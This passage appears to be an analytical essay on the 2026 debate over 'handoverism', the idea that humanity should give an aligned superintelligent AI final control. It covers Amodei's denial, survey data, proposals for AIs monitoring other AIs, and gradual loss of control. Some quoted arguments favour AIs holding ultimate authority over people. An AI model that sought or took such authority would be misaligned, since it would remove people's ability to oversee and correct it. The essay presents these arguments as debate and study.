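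Kulveit's account makes at least one testable prediction. He says the discomfort is strongest among the people closest to developing advanced AI, so successionism should be more common at the leading AI companies than among computer scientists who work on other things. The guests at Faggella's symposium can't settle the matter, because he chose whom to invite. A proper survey might, but it would show only who believes in succession. Anyone who disagreed with Sutton would still have to find the mistake in his four steps.

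## The 2026 dispute over handing control to an aligned AI

Sutton expects machines to end up in charge whatever anyone decides. In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI companies argued over whether humans should put an AI in charge on purpose. Most of them want humanity to survive, and many have spent years trying to make AI safe. But anyone who judges successors by their values will find it hard to object to a successor that shares ours, so an aligned AI can look like a safe choice to run the world. The view that people should choose such a handover became known as "handoverism".

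### Steering the future and mattering in it

Laine, who wrote the parable of the plastic forest, divides successionism into two kinds. Control successionists think human judgement should not steer the future. Experiential successionists think a universe in which only AIs had experiences could have moral worth, and might even be better than one with humans in it. A person can hold the first view without the second, wanting AI to steer the future but believing that human lives are what make it worth having.

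Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk recently repeated his old prediction that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". A family can care a great deal about its Labrador's happiness, but the dog doesn't choose where the family lives. After a handover, people might have far more freedom than a dog and still be in a similar position. The AI would be humanity's successor even with eight billion humans alive, because it would have taken over their role in shaping the future.

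Laine accepts some loss of control, because governments now have to consist of flawed humans and provably incorruptible AIs might make better governments possible. He would still like a human to check the overall strategy, in case the AIs pursue some measure of success at the expense of everything it leaves out, though he admits that human leaders have a mixed record. He is much more troubled by the idea that humans shouldn't make choices or judgments at all, even about their own lives.

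He thinks both kinds of successionism treat moral value as something abstract, with no special connection to an "ape-descended hominid", and that much of the philosophy popular around San Francisco tends toward the same view. Alignment work can also lead to successionism. Researchers who try to give an AI good values usually also want humans to be able to correct it, in case the researchers have made a mistake. If they ever became certain they hadn't, the value criterion alone would give them no obvious reason to keep humans in charge.

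Laine's proposed remedy is "a certain territoriality", in which people may protect themselves and pursue their own goals without first proving that those goals are best for the universe. One reader replied that the founders of AI companies could claim the same right, and so could an AI that wanted the whole universe. Williams's resisters had a similar problem, since loyalty to their own side gave them no argument to offer the other side.

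### Teslo's report from San Francisco

On 11 November, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo described a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred something else, but he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he thought this one much better than everyone dying. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) says that many people in San Francisco regard a handover as one of the better possibilities. Humans would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a civilisation, or when most of humanity would get to consent to it.

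According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. The figure is best treated as a rough impression, since she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks and drew on what people there had told her. She thinks outright successionism is much less common, though she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

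It also depends on what counts as support. The man in her story expects a handover and prefers it to extinction, which is different from wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls handover the "silent consensus." He told Mills the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though they don't always think a handover would be good.

### The case for letting the AI decide

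Supporters often compare handing over control to adopting self-driving cars. If statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Similarly, Mills explains, supporters think that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational, or even unethical.

In an essay that Teslo quotes, Scott Alexander, who defended humanity's right to destroy an alien fleet, imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. He would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and asks why we shouldn't simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The essay describes five versions of handover, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.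 The instruction comes from the God version, which Teslo thinks Alexander favours. Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people.

A hypothetical example shows why Alexander's position is attractive. Suppose an aligned AI gets 95 out of every 100 yes-or-no decisions right, humans get 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 of the decisions, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. If humans overrule the AI whenever they disagree, they will correct 4 mistakes and make 19 new ones. Overruling it brings no offsetting benefit, because the AI wants exactly what they want.

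But people would have to know that the AI was aligned. If a misaligned AI got every decision wrong by our standards, handing over control would beat human rule on average only if the chance of misalignment were below about 16%. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and the people checking would be much less capable than the AI.

Self-driving cars are also a poor guide to a permanent handover. They make millions of trips, enough to judge how safe they are, and a government can take them off the road if they start killing people. Humanity would hand over its future only once and could not take it back. An arrangement that people could cancel would provide most of the same benefits, at least as long as they could still cancel it.

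Even perfect alignment might not be enough, because people value doing some things themselves. Someone who longs to write a novel won't be satisfied if a ghostwriter with identical taste writes a better one. If people value self-government in the same way, an AI that held all our values would count a handover as a loss. If it were told to arrange the world as it saw fit, it might put humans back in charge, much as Yudkowsky hoped that people would eventually vote to take over from extrapolated volition. Alexander could happily accept that result. But humans would then govern themselves only because the AI allowed it, and the AI could take that power back.

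*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which doesn't always require control over the AI. A passenger who tells the driver where to go controls the journey in this sense, even if he can't drive. Control also comes at different levels. Under Alexander's instruction, people could still choose their careers and friends, and might get what they wanted more often than they do now, but they would give up choosing humanity's destination.

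### Amodei's denial

On 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to a much larger audience, and the argument soon became a quarrel between companies. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

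On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that rival executives were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with the company's internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide, which became public during a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

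Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that people would want AI to take over decisions where lives and safety were at stake. In 2024 he suggested that AIs might lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them. That year he also described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources based on what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using judgements derived from human values. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

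Amodei answered on X the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In the post, which Castro quotes, he wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently. He therefore rejects the argument from better decisions, because he thinks people have a claim to make the decision themselves even if the AI is right 95 times out of 100.

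He accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He favours a lot of automation of the second kind, but thinks it may need limits, especially when AI helps build the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while selling products that automate similar work.

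Driving a car is clearly a task, and deciding whether to go to war is clearly part of governing. Distributing an economy's resources is harder to classify, but it looks much more like governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks, so it is unclear how he would classify that example now.

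The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything else he knew Amodei to have said publicly. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that AIs will of course make some decisions, as the one writing his code already did. He also thinks "top AI executives" in the Axios report largely means OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

The dispute also reached Time magazine, where Marshall (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. The term "sovereignty" is useful here because a sovereign can delegate nearly all the work of government and still keep final authority.

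On 5 December Connor Williams replied that he did not believe Amodei. Williams had argued in October that handoverism, which he defines as the belief that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over the direction of our species, was mainstream among effective altruists. He thinks Amodei's writing, along with much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, makes it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover.

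Most of the remarks in the Axios report don't meet that definition. An AI could drive every car and run every laboratory without deciding where our species goes. The imagined economy comes closer, but Amodei presented it as one possibility among others. His colleagues' statements are better evidence about the company than about him, and his colleagues don't all agree. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, has disavowed the "silent consensus" too.

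### Whether anyone has another plan

Mowshowitz is more interested in what people who reject a handover would do instead than in who supports one. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better idea, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will work something out. He thinks every alternative he has looked at is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI.

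Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes one of those alternatives. He wants humans to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs, and by keeping aligned AIs far enough ahead of misaligned ones to hold them in check. He concedes that this will fail on the present path, and that we would quickly lose control. It could work only if something limited the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a limit.

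Without a limit, people could lose control without deciding to give it up. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon observes that opposing a handover is easy in principle, but organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to the machines because those that do succeed. Suppose a bank's directors keep the right to overrule the AI that approves its loans. They study every disputed case until a rival bank stops doing so and takes their customers. Ten years later they still have that right, but they sign whatever the AI recommends because none of them can follow its reasons.

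The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar for everyone. In remarks that Castro quotes, he imagines that within five to twenty years no human will understand finance, politics or science, although there will still be "clouds and trees and cats". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* quotes Kulveit and colleagues, who describe how economies, cultures and states could drift away from what people want until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The bank's directors have lost control by that paper's definition, since they can no longer set goals that make any difference.

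This makes Amodei's distinction harder to maintain, because if AIs do enough of the tasks, people may have nothing left to govern with. It also lets supporters of handover argue that if humans are going to lose control anyway, they might do better to choose a carefully tested AI than to come to depend on whichever ones sold best. But that argument works only if humans can slow down for long enough to build and test such an AI, in which case they may also have time to find a way to stay in charge.

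### Transformed humans and newly built minds

An aligned AI might also help people to stop being human, as transhumanists hope. Torres distinguishes transhumanists from AI successionists, but argued in October 2026 that both groups' plans would end biological humanity. Torres also predicted more public quarrels over whether our replacements should be transformed humans or newly built AIs, which would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

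Torres counts Altman as a transhumanist because Altman has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and has signed up with Nectome, a startup that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. Torres also includes Amodei, who has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he also mentioned risks. None of this amounts to wanting our species to die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that he wanted that. The charge of favoring human extinction depends on a prediction that posthumans, once they ran the world, would find ordinary humans useless and want the resources we consume.

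By the lineage criterion, an investor who replaced his body piece by piece would descend from us by transformation, whereas a newly built AI would descend from us only culturally. By the value criterion, the AI might be the better heir. If the investor edited out his sympathy and the AI had plenty, the AI would have more of what we care about. Someone who holds the kind criterion would probably reject both.

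Uploads make the difference in lineage less clear. Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that uploading a mind would not upload the person. If an upload were you, one copy could run in France and another in China, and if one died, you would be both alive and dead. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. The investor Peter Thiel, who wants people to transform their bodies and live forever, also rejects uploading and told an interviewer, "I'd rather have my body."

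If Torres is right, an upload is a new being modelled on someone who has died, which makes it more like an AI trained on human writing. But one being can descend from another without being the same person, as a daughter does from her mother, and an upload would be based far more closely on one person's life than any language model is. So transhumanists who upload themselves might leave heirs even if they don't survive as the uploads.

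Some people want posthumans to exist but not to replace us. Torres calls this the coexistence view and considers it totally implausible. A good reply is that humans would need very few resources. In Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, humans become unimaginably rich on 0.01% of the resources, and posthumans who cared about us even slightly could spare that. Torres's doubt is much more convincing for posthumans who don't care about us at all, since they would have no reason to leave us even that much.

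Transformed humans would at first have a reason to care about ordinary humans, who would include many of their parents and friends. That reason would weaken over time, since few people make sacrifices for very distant relatives. Ordinary humans could ask for a lasting guarantee, but someone stronger than the transformed humans would have to enforce it, and the obvious candidate is an aligned AI. Coexistence might therefore require people to hand at least some of their power to such an AI.

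### What the public would accept

Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that Amodei cannot consistently call for democratic control of AI while building machines to replace people. Lovely writes that nobody voted for that, and nobody would if given the chance.

Two days later a poll gave this some support. The firm Blue Rose Research had asked slightly more than 2,000 people, whom it selected to be representative of American adults, about futures that AI companies would regard as a success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, summarises the answers:

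| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

With a sample of this size, chance would usually move a figure by only about two percentage points, but the wording of a question can move it much more. Someone who wants humans to make "all major decisions" may be thinking of wars and elections, and might still let an AI choose her cancer treatment. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% wanted humans to make all major decisions but didn't reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some of them may have been unsure.

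People also have different reasons for wanting humans in charge. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Improving an AI's values would not answer that objection. Teslo thinks most people sense that AI would take away the influence they have through their work and their place in institutions. That worry might ease if they could keep their influence another way.

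Supporters of handover can reply that these are first reactions to something nobody has experienced. Extrapolated volition would count what people would want if they knew more, and people might come to trust an AI government as they came to trust lifts without attendants. But passengers learned to trust those lifts by riding in them, and they could take the stairs if they preferred.
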